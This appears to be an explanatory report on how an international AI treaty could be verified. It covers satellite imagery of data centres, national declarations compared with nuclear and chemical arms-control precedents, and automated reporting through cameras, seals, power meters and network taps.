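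If a fan makes two turns a second and the satellite records its colour bands a twentieth of a second apart, the blades turn 36 degrees between one band and the next. This leaves coloured streaks in the fan's opening that a stopped fan would not produce. The absence of streaks is weaker evidence that a fan has stopped, because a turning fan also looks still if each blade happens to reach the next one's position during the delay. *Site monitoring and activity detection of wind turbines* (Gärtner, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) used the same effect to tell whether wind turbines were turning, by comparing the positions of the blades and their shadows in different bands.

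Epoch uses the streaks together with other signs. At Horinger, it judged one building to be operating in June 2025 because construction was complete and some fans had coloured streaks. In March 2026, what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that the building was still in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats streaks on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes streaks on a few fans but construction equipment still on the site, and Epoch records the site's computing power as zero. A few streaks are weak evidence that a building is operating, because contractors have to test fans before it opens.

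Turning fans show that a data centre's cooling is on, but not how hard the chips are working or what they are running. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. The fans would turn whether the chips were doing a forbidden training run or serving chatbot customers.

### Two sites compared with their owners' claims

The Federation of American Scientists study tests these methods on one data centre under construction and one in operation. Its author had earlier helped Epoch with satellite analysis, so the study is not a fully independent check of Epoch's approach. But it does compare the images with public claims and permits.

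The first site is at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced a data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each, to open by the third quarter of 2025. It said work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement, at 10-metre resolution, supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed ground. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a road.

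On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June still show work on the foundation layers. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. If Khazna meant the frame by "steel structures", its claim was about four months early, though it may have meant something else. The same announcement gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which fits the images much better than the original date.

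A treaty body could check a declared construction schedule in the same way. Construction of a data centre passes through visible stages, from site clearing and foundations to the steel frame, roof, power supply and cooling. The whole project usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Images of the foundations may even show where the rows of computer racks will stand, which the roof later hides. But the analyst knew what to look for at Ajman. An image from May 2024, before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies a future data centre.

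The second site is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has about 200,000 AI chips. Epoch's cooling model estimated its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. But the upper estimate is two and a half times the lower, so the range would be nearly useless for checking compliance with a treaty limit.

The estimate based on the substations was better. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst assumed it had the same capacity, which the utility's plans confirmed. The total was 308 MW, close to the actual supply of 300 MW. But this worked because an American utility had labelled its own substations on a satellite photograph. An analyst looking at a closed military site would have no such figures.

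Colossus also offers the clearest example of imagery exposing a breach. Local permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken in spring 2025 from an aeroplane sent by campaigners showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and it later received approval for 15 permanent ones. The federation's study argues that satellites could have counted the 35 turbines too, which is plausible, since a satellite image from October 2025 shows the remaining 12. The difference between aeroplanes and satellites matters for a treaty because, unlike a satellite, a foreign aeroplane needs permission to fly over a country.

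### Errors and coverage

The manufacturers' data behind Epoch's cooling model suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, but Epoch's results have been more accurate than that. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as power inferred from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using these same cases, so they are not a strict test. Overall, Epoch judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

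Suppose a treaty limited each data centre to 100 MW and analysts estimated one at 120 MW. There would be an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 86 and 168 MW. This would justify asking questions or requesting a visit, but not an accusation. More sources help. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of the power per building, some from reported figures rather than images. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

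The method does not work at some sites. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

When Epoch AI launched its database of data centres in November 2025, it covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power and left out about 85%. According to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 American sites then in the database held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly described the 15% as the share Epoch had mapped, but TechSpot reported it as the share that was hidden.

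Coverage has grown quickly. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 sites in its database, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many chips are in use.

These figures do not measure how well satellites would find hidden sites. Much of the missing capacity is in places that no one is hiding, because Epoch puts large sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch found many of the sites it covers with the help of announcements and permits, which a government running a secret project would not publish. A verifier with a superpower's satellites and the right to demand records could do better than Epoch, though it would also face an opponent that was trying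 to hide.

### How large a site a forbidden run would need

The electricity that a training run needs depends on its size and on how quickly it must finish. If each chip can perform *r* operations a second and the developer achieves a fraction *u* of that rate, a run of *C* operations in time *T* needs

*N* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *u* × *T*)

chips. Assume that an H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that training achieves 40% of it, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts once servers, networking and cooling are included. The earlier calculations assumed lower-precision arithmetic, for which an H100's peak speed is about twice as high. With that peak speed and the same 40%, each run would take about half as long.

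A thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in 29 days. They would need about 1.4 MW, roughly the demand of 1,400 American homes. The federation's study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit in ordinary buildings and lack distinctive outdoor equipment. A run at the treaty's ceiling therefore needs about 1/35 of the power of the smallest sites suitable for imagery, according to the study's range.

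For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the US bill on frontier developers, the same thousand chips would take almost eight years. To finish in 29 days, a developer would need 100,000 chips and 140 MW, which is well within the range that satellites handle. But a patient developer needs fewer chips:

| Size of run | Chips and power to finish in 29 days | Chips and power to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
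| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 chips, 1.4 MW | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 chips, 14 MW | 2,900 chips, 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 chips, 140 MW | 29,000 chips, 41 MW |

Imagery would therefore suit a treaty that limited only the largest runs, and even then a slower run could fall just below the range. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, imagery could show little more than that known large sites had closed or stopped growing. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities corresponds to about 22 kilowatts, which no satellite could distinguish in a city.

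Better chips will widen the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every two years. If that continued, the same 29-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 0.35 MW four years from now.

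Without a treaty, AI data centres are becoming easier to spot from space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the computation that goes into frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers have built larger and more conspicuous sites to supply it. Under a treaty, large sites would be declared or idle, and anyone who wanted to cheat would have good reason to keep the work small, so analysts would have to look for smaller operations.

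### The dispute over the value of imagery

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to work out from them the number of chips, their type and their power consumption. The federation accepts in its own study that no satellite can see the chips, but argues that images can independently confirm construction and visible equipment, and can support broad estimates of capacity.

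Epoch's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power capacity from satellite images, at least for large sites with visible cooling. They were right to be pessimistic about identifying chip types, as the differences between the Omaha buildings show. Measuring actual power consumption also still requires meters inside the site.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also sceptical in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND. Heim is a co-author, so this is not an entirely independent opinion. The paper sets out six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, monitoring devices beside them and whistleblower programmes. Satellite and aerial images are on a separate list of 15 mechanisms it calls "merely supplemental". A mechanism is on that list if it cannot complete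 any of the main verification tasks or if a state could clearly get round it even when others used it well.

In that test, a government is determined to conceal a violation. In the Ajman and Colossus cases, companies overstated their progress or exceeded a permit, but neither tried to hide its site from satellites. The federation's evidence is sound, but it does not answer Baker and colleagues' objection. It also supports part of that objection, since the federation admits in its study that analysts may be unable to find even a very large data centre without first knowing its location.

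Because of the same difficulty, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and would not count on detecting secret data centres. The chips are closer than the buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over several sites, so that each site might need only a few thousand chips. On the assumptions above, a site with 5,000 H100s would use about 7 MW.

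Small sites would be hard to identify from above for that reason alone. Shared sites are also difficult, because forbidden work might occupy part of a data centre whose cooling and power supply also serve lawful customers. An underground site would hide its halls but would still need electricity and a way to release heat. Epoch AI stresses how hard it is to conceal the massive chillers that a large site requires. This is a good reason to doubt that a site of hundreds of megawatts could be kept secret, but a weak reason to doubt it of a five-megawatt site.

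Baker and colleagues think satellites are useful even where a state can evade them. Hiding a data centre costs more than building one in the open and involves more people, who may include specialist contractors. Any of them could become a whistleblower or an intelligence source. Satellites could thus make secret projects easier to detect by other means, even if they never photograph one. But this works only if someone will listen to the contractor's staff and can send inspectors to the place they name.

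## Declarations and how they are checked

A declaration is a state's formal report, made under an agreement, on its own sites, equipment or activities. Under an AI treaty, declarations could supply much of the information that satellite images lack, such as the addresses of small data centres and the types of chip inside them. Each state writes its own declaration, so a state with something to hide can lie. Arms control treaties still rely on declarations, partly because even a false one is useful to a verifier.

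### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement covers. A state that reports 40,000 chips at a site with 60,000 has made an incorrect declaration. If it reports that site accurately but omits a second one, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the declaration gives the inspector a list to sample from. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips by serial number, but 5,000 are not where it says they are. An inspector who asks to see 50 chips chosen at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Completeness can't be checked this way because the inspector has no list of undeclared chips.

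For two decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that states declared. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and the agency's members then confirmed that the IAEA had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material as well. However, the IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot effectively check whether a declaration is complete unless the state cooperates closely. For 2025, it could conclude that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

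A false declaration helps a verifier because it commits the state to a claim that evidence can contradict. A high power reading at a data centre proves little if the state has reported nothing about the site, but it may be impossible to explain if the state has reported 40,000 chips there. A treaty can also make a false report a breach in itself, so that the verifier need not prove what the extra chips were for. To go undetected, the false figure has to agree with sales records, electricity bills and the memories of staff, many of which are outside the government's control.

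However, a cheating state that knows exactly what the verifier can measure can write a false declaration that fits those measurements. Declarations therefore work best when they are detailed and the state has to make them before it learns what evidence the verifier has.

### Accounts for nuclear material

Civilian nuclear material has the most developed system of declarations, which the IAEA (2016) sets out in a guide for states. A state first creates a national authority to collect records from its nuclear facilities. It then sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, with a design questionnaire for each facility that describes the layout, the route material takes through the facility and how the operator measures the material.

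The agency uses these details to divide facilities into "material balance areas", within which operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. The state reports changes in each area's stock, usually within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator measures the whole stock, and the state sends in the result. The two sets of figures should agree:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

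Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300, ships 280 and finds 517 at the end. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on how accurately the plant can measure, so analysts compare the missing amount with its estimated uncertainty (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). Three missing kilograms would be unremarkable if the uncertainty were two kilograms, but alarming if it were 0.2. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1% would be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually.

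The agency also compares different states' reports. If one state reports an export, another should report the matching import. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, puts the number of transactions reported to the IAEA at about 900,000 a year, of which some 500,000 are transfers within or between countries.

The timing of declarations matters too. States once had to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. Under a rule the IAEA's board approved in 1992, they must send it as soon as they decide to build. A similar rule for data centres would let analysts follow construction in satellite images from the start. Any large data centre being built without a declaration would then be suspicious before any chips were installed.

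### Chemical plants, missiles and laboratories

The declarations required by the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 cover private industry. The convention's three lists of chemicals run from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, to substances such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk. Companies report to a national authority, which declares every plant above a threshold to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The threshold is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas, and 30 tonnes for phosgene. States declare their plants' planned activities for the coming year each autumn, and their actual activities for the previous year each spring. Inspectors visit a selection of plants to compare the declarations with the equipment and records there. Importing and exporting states both report their trade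 in many of these chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two figures.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Confirming that declarations are complete has also been difficult. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Ten years later, the OPCW still could not confirm that this was everything.

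New START's twice-yearly data exchanges updated a shared database of both sides' forces. Between exchanges, each side had to report most changes within five days, and the two sent each other about 25,000 notifications in twelve years. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had arrived in the country. The host then had to stop moving missiles at the base and state how many warheads each one carried before the inspectors chose a missile to examine, so it could not change its figures to suit their choice.

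Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also exchange annual reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but no one has a mandate to verify them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* reports that the last major attempt to agree on verification failed in 2001, and that a working group created in 2022 had by December 2025 produced only draft reports recommending another group. According to the convention's 2025 figures, 113 states had submitted reports and 74 of them had restricted access to theirs. The article warns that software working only from public reports would therefore scrutinise the most open states and miss the rest. An AI treaty that required reports but gave no one the power to check them would have a similar flaw, because honest states would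 expose themselves to questions without gaining any assurance about the others.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May. Until then, the agency had officially known of only a small research reactor and a related test assembly (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The report added a second reactor, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a "radiochemical laboratory" at Yongbyon. The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had extracted, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods in 1990.

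These were precise claims that a laboratory could test. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Americium builds up in plutonium at a known rate after extraction, so analysts can estimate when the plutonium was extracted. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from its production, and by July the results no longer fitted the declaration. They indicated several extractions instead of one, and the waste did not match the plutonium. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and waste to two odd gloves, each of which must have a partner somewhere. But inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

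North Korea had agreed to some of this sampling voluntarily. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, a US national laboratory, people involved in the case recall that the North Koreans did not know how much the new techniques could reveal. If they had known, they might have written a different declaration.

Inspectors needed the rest of the waste to work out how much plutonium was missing. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992, agency officials visited two sites at Yongbyon that they suspected were linked to nuclear waste. One proved to have no nuclear purpose. The other was a building that their hosts described as single-storey, and the officials saw only military equipment inside. They later saw American satellite pictures, taken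 during the building's construction, that showed a lower floor since hidden by landscaping. Other pictures showed that North Korea had covered a different site with earth that autumn, removed the road to it and planted trees. That site's layout closely resembled that of a nuclear waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew.

On 9 February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection to take samples at the building and the buried site. It had never before demanded one at an undeclared location. North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the pictures, and that a military label did not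 exempt a site from inspection.

Later that month the agency's board met in closed session, examined the pictures together with the laboratory findings, and supported the demand without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which only invited it to comply.

North Korea's declaration gave the agency a definite claim to test, and the samples showed that the claim could not be true. Satellite pictures then showed inspectors where to look. Without the declaration and the samples, the pictures would have meant much less, since a buried building at a nuclear centre could have many purposes. Only a visit could have shown how much plutonium was missing, and it never took place. The board therefore based its finding on the denial of access and did not accuse North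 Korea of hiding any particular amount.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its working reactor in a way that made the reactor's history almost impossible to reconstruct. A deal with the United States that October froze its nuclear programme but postponed full inspection by at least five years. Fischer thinks Washington chose to accept doubt about past plutonium production in order to stop further production. A decade after North Korea made its declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it.

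The agency now has the opposite problem in Iran, where it lacks an up-to-date declaration to test. After the attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025, Iran stopped reporting on the affected facilities and kept inspectors out of them. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations, reports and access. By June the agency had reached no conclusion for 2025 about the material it could not check, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

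### What a state would declare about AI

An AI treaty could combine features of all these systems. States would declare their data centres as they declare nuclear plants, collect the information from private companies as they do for chemicals, and update it as often as the parties to New START did.

| Declaration | Evidence that could contradict it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
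| Location and power capacity of each site | Satellite images, permits, grid connections | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Number and type of chips | Manufacturers' sales, customs records, checks of serial numbers | Smuggling and resale |
| Owners and main users | Company registers, contracts, payments | Shell companies |
| Large training runs, with dates, chips and total FLOP | Power records, chip logs, interviews with staff | Most of it requires access to the site |

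Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into declared and undeclared uses of large-scale computing. When a state declares a training run, the verifier must establish whether the run took place as described and whether it was lawful. For example, a developer could truthfully report training data that contained prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody noticed. A state can also carry out a secret run, either on chips it has declared or on chips it has hidden.

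This gives a cheat four routes. Suppose a verifier would catch 90% of violations on three of them but only 30% of those in hidden data centres. A well-informed cheat would choose a hidden data centre, and better checks on declared runs would not raise the 30% risk of being caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. They also note that small violations on several routes could add up to a large one, and suggest lowering the threshold for each route to allow for this.

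Their scheme covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Scher and colleagues would need much more detailed accounts to enforce their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, because a few unlisted servers could be a violation.

Declaring owners and users would help assign blame. If a secret run were discovered in a rented data centre, the culprit might be the customer, the cloud company or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest making companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations, so that failing to report would itself be a sign of complicity.

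### When the chip accounts do not balance

Imagine a state that makes no AI chips of its own and declares 100,000 H100s, all on one campus. The verifier compares this with the records of foreign suppliers and customs offices:

| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Imports | 120,000 |
| Less re-exports | 5,000 |
| Less chips with proof of destruction | 3,000 |
| Chips that should be in the country | 112,000 |
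| Chips declared | 100,000 |
| Chips unaccounted for | 12,000 |

The verifier then checks the campus's electricity use. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier, the declared chips would need 140 megawatts (MW) if they all ran at full power. The grid operator's records show that the campus used an average of 154 MW over a month. Ten thousand more H100s at full power would account for the difference, so most of the missing chips may be on the campus.

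But this is not yet proof. If each chip needed 1.54 kilowatts, perhaps because of inefficient cooling, the declared chips could explain the whole reading. The missing 12,000 chips might be in a warehouse, or smugglers might have taken them abroad. The state would still have to explain both gaps, and inspectors could test its explanations by counting the chips on the campus and visiting the warehouse.

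A lower power reading, such as 110 MW, would be more worrying. It would match the campus's declaration, since data centres rarely run at full power, and the missing chips would then probably be somewhere else. Together they would need only about 17 MW, too little for satellites to find them reliably. On the earlier assumptions, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days.

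The comparison depends on the accuracy of the import figures, which here come from other countries. A state that makes its own chips, as China does, also controls the records of how many it has made. The verifier would need inspectors at that state's chip factories before it could rely on the comparison.

### The objection from secrecy

Declarations could expose the secrets of the states and companies that make them. A rival could learn how much computing power a company has and when it is preparing a new model, or use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage or missile strikes. Armed forces would be especially reluctant to declare what they run.

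Baker and colleagues reply that the risk depends on what a state declares. The ownership and location of chips are less sensitive than their use, because declarations of use would include the models, data and code. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk of attack, and Baker and colleagues argue that deterrence and physical protection can reduce that risk. The precedent only partly supports their case, because a hardened silo or a submarine at sea could survive a first strike, whereas a data centre is an ordinary building that cannot move. Analysts already publish the locations and estimated capacity of many large data centres, so declaring those would reveal little, but a state would risk much more by declaring small military sites.

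Existing treaties also limit who can see sensitive information. The IAEA's board examined the evidence about North Korea in a closed session. If a plant uses a commercially sensitive process, a state can ask for a special material balance area around that process, so that inspectors can account for the material entering and leaving without seeing the process. Inspectors under an AI treaty could likewise count the chips in a data hall without access to the models that run on them.

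Declarations of use need stronger protection. A developer could submit only a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The verifier would learn nothing useful about the contents but could detect whether the developer later substituted a different record. To check the contents, Baker and colleagues suggest secure computers that would run agreed tests on a developer's files and release only a brief result, such as a pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit organisation OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the technology to be hackable, and the owner of the computers might be a hostile state with years to work on them. An early treaty would therefore do better to start with declarations of sites and chips, and to require detailed declarations of use only once the secure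 computers had withstood serious attempts to break them.

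## Automated reporting by cameras, sensors and chips

In automated reporting, instruments at a site send data to the verifier without an official writing each report. A camera that photographs a storeroom every few minutes does this, and a meter that reported a data centre's power use every hour would too. A declaration, by contrast, is an official's account of the site, which may be months old.

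Such a device sends data to one state from inside a building that another controls, so both have reasons to distrust it. The verifier must know that the data are authentic, that is, that they come from the right device, that nobody has altered them and that the device is still observing what it should. The host must know that the device sends only the agreed data.

Digital signatures let a verifier check that a device's data have not been altered. The device holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a short code from each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. But a signature protects data only after the device has recorded them. A camera pointed at the wrong room still produces correctly signed photographs, so the instruments also need tamper-resistant cases and occasional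 visits.

The host's problem is harder. If the device signs its messages but does not encrypt them, the host can read everything that leaves the building, but the messages may still carry hidden information. Simmons (1998), in *The History of Subliminal Channels*, recalls a system that the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Signatures would have shown that the messages were genuine, but they were later found to be able to carry hidden bits, and ten such bits are enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos.

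A real case of this kind later occurred in Iraq, where UN inspectors in the 1990s monitored weapons sites with remote cameras that sent their pictures through relay towers. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in this system, without the UN agency's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had left Iraq three months earlier, and their agency never went back.

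### Cameras and seals at nuclear sites

The IAEA has the longest experience of automated reporting from inside states' facilities. In 2023 it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, checked about 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Cameras and radiation detectors can follow operations that last for weeks, such as refuelling a reactor, and either transmit the data or store them for the next inspection. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or a piece of equipment, but it does not keep anyone out.

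According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems had fewer than one failure per thousand uses in the year to June 2025. This figure covers breakdowns and does not measure resistance to tampering. Software trained to recognise relevant events now helps inspectors review camera images at seven facilities in Canada. Inspectors can check a newer type of seal on site, so they need to send fewer seals back to headquarters.

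The IAEA's use of remote monitoring has grown without replacing inspectors. The American Nuclear Society reports 137 remotely monitored facilities and 13,612 days of fieldwork in a year with 3,011 field verifications. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives that number of verifications for 2018. By 2023, remotely monitored facilities had increased by a fifth, nuclear material under safeguards by 11%, and days in the field by 5%. The instruments may have helped the agency cope with more material, though other changes in its methods could also explain the figures. Only about one in eight of the sites under safeguards transmitted data remotely, and the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* includes expanding the practice among its goals.

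Remote data are especially valuable where visits are dangerous. In Ukraine, unattended instruments monitor the Chornobyl store that receives used fuel from three nuclear power plants. The IAEA has also approved routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. But instruments need electricity and a working connection. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike in May 2026 damaged an electrical installation at the Emirates' Barakah nuclear plant, which then needed backup diesel generators.

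The host can also end the monitoring. Inspectors call an unbroken record of where material has been "continuity of knowledge". An article from Georgia Tech explains that once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, that record is lost, along with confidence in what is happening at the site. From February 2021 Iran let some of the agency's cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency could not later establish how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. After a similar gap at a data centre, inspectors could recount the chips, but the count would not show how the chips had been used.

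### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. About nine in ten of these 337 facilities are ready. The plan includes 170 seismic stations to detect shaking in the ground, 11 stations to detect sound in the oceans, and 60 to detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Another 80 stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of these are also meant to detect radioactive xenon gas.

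The main seismic stations send signed data continuously to a centre in Vienna by satellite and ground links. Secondary stations send data on request. Computers and then analysts combine the signals to locate each event. Member states receive the data through their own national centres.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. More than 20 seismic stations registered the first, in October 2006, although its yield was below a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up xenon that analysts traced to the test. The xenon mattered because seismic waves can reveal an explosion but can't show that it was nuclear. Xenon detection is less dependable than seismic detection. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test, which 94 seismic stations registered, xenon took 55 days to appear at Takasaki in Japan. By then,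 less than a thousandth of the xenon-133 was left, because it decays by half about every five days.

Host states operate the stations and can stop them. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa in northern Russia, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Russia said sending the data was voluntary. The missing data drew attention to the accident, and stations in other countries kept working.

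The comparison with AI is weakest here. A seismic station records signals from far beyond its host's borders, and dozens of other stations register the same explosion. A sensor in a data centre monitors only its host's chips, and if it stops, no instrument abroad can supply the missing data. Its data are also much more sensitive than seismic records.

### Missile tests and fishing boats

During a test, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. These signals, called telemetry, also help a rival estimate how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. START I required both sides to broadcast telemetry without encryption, with narrow exceptions, and to hand over the recordings afterwards with the information needed to interpret them.

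False telemetry would have been hard to pass off, because the testing side's own engineers needed accurate measurements and the other side could compare the recordings with signals it had intercepted. New START required less, with the parties exchanging telemetry from at most five launches a year and the testing side choosing which ones. An AI treaty could similarly use records that developers already need, such as the error rate that engineers watch throughout a training run. A developer could still keep a second, false set of records, but would have to make it consistent with the power readings and the finished model.

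Automated reporting covers only part of the fishing industry. Many large vessels carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) found more than 55,000 gaps in these signals between 2017 and 2019 that apparently occurred because crews had switched off the transponder. These gaps hid up to 6% of the fishing fleet's activity.

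Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) instead compared the signals with satellite images, in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. They found that between 72% and 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. Many were probably not required to broadcast, so this is not a measure of illegal fishing. But vessels outside the system accounted for far more of the missing activity than crews inside it who switched off their transponders. Sensors in declared data centres would similarly provide no information about undeclared ones.

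### Measuring power and traffic in a data centre

For AI, the simplest instruments would be meters on the power supply, with heat sensors as a check. Baker and colleagues would use such sensors to check that a developer has declared all the computing at a site. The developer declares every job its chips have run. The verifier re-runs a sample of those jobs to confirm that they are genuine, and uses the sensors to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared jobs add up to that total, no computing is left over for a hidden run.

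At a large site the accounts would have to be very precise. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the computing is the work of 1,000 chips, which on the earlier assumptions is enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. A verifier whose estimate could be wrong by 1% could therefore rule out a month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a run at the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

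Re-running jobs is also slow and expensive. A verifier that re-ran 1% of this site's work would need about 1,000 H100s of its own, in a building that both sides trusted. If the site declared 1,000 equal jobs a month and 50 were false, a random sample of ten would have a 40% chance of including a false one. After six monthly samples the chance would be 95%, but the forbidden model might have been finished long before then.

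Power meters already exist, but Baker and colleagues say that much else still needs to be developed, including a reliable way to predict how much power a given job should use, tests that can recognise fabricated jobs, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and the trusted computers themselves. Recognising training from its pattern of power use alone would be simpler, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a determined state. They are more hopeful if the verifier has temporary access to the code to learn which patterns lawful jobs produce.

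Network taps on the cables between chips could provide more detail. The thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and a tap would copy some of this traffic so that a secure computer could compare it with the declared job. This could show what kind of work the chips did as well as how much. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, though the strongest would need new hardware beside the chips. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that researchers still needed to design and manufacture suitable taps, and to find a way to establish from the traffic that a group of chips ran the declared job and nothing else.

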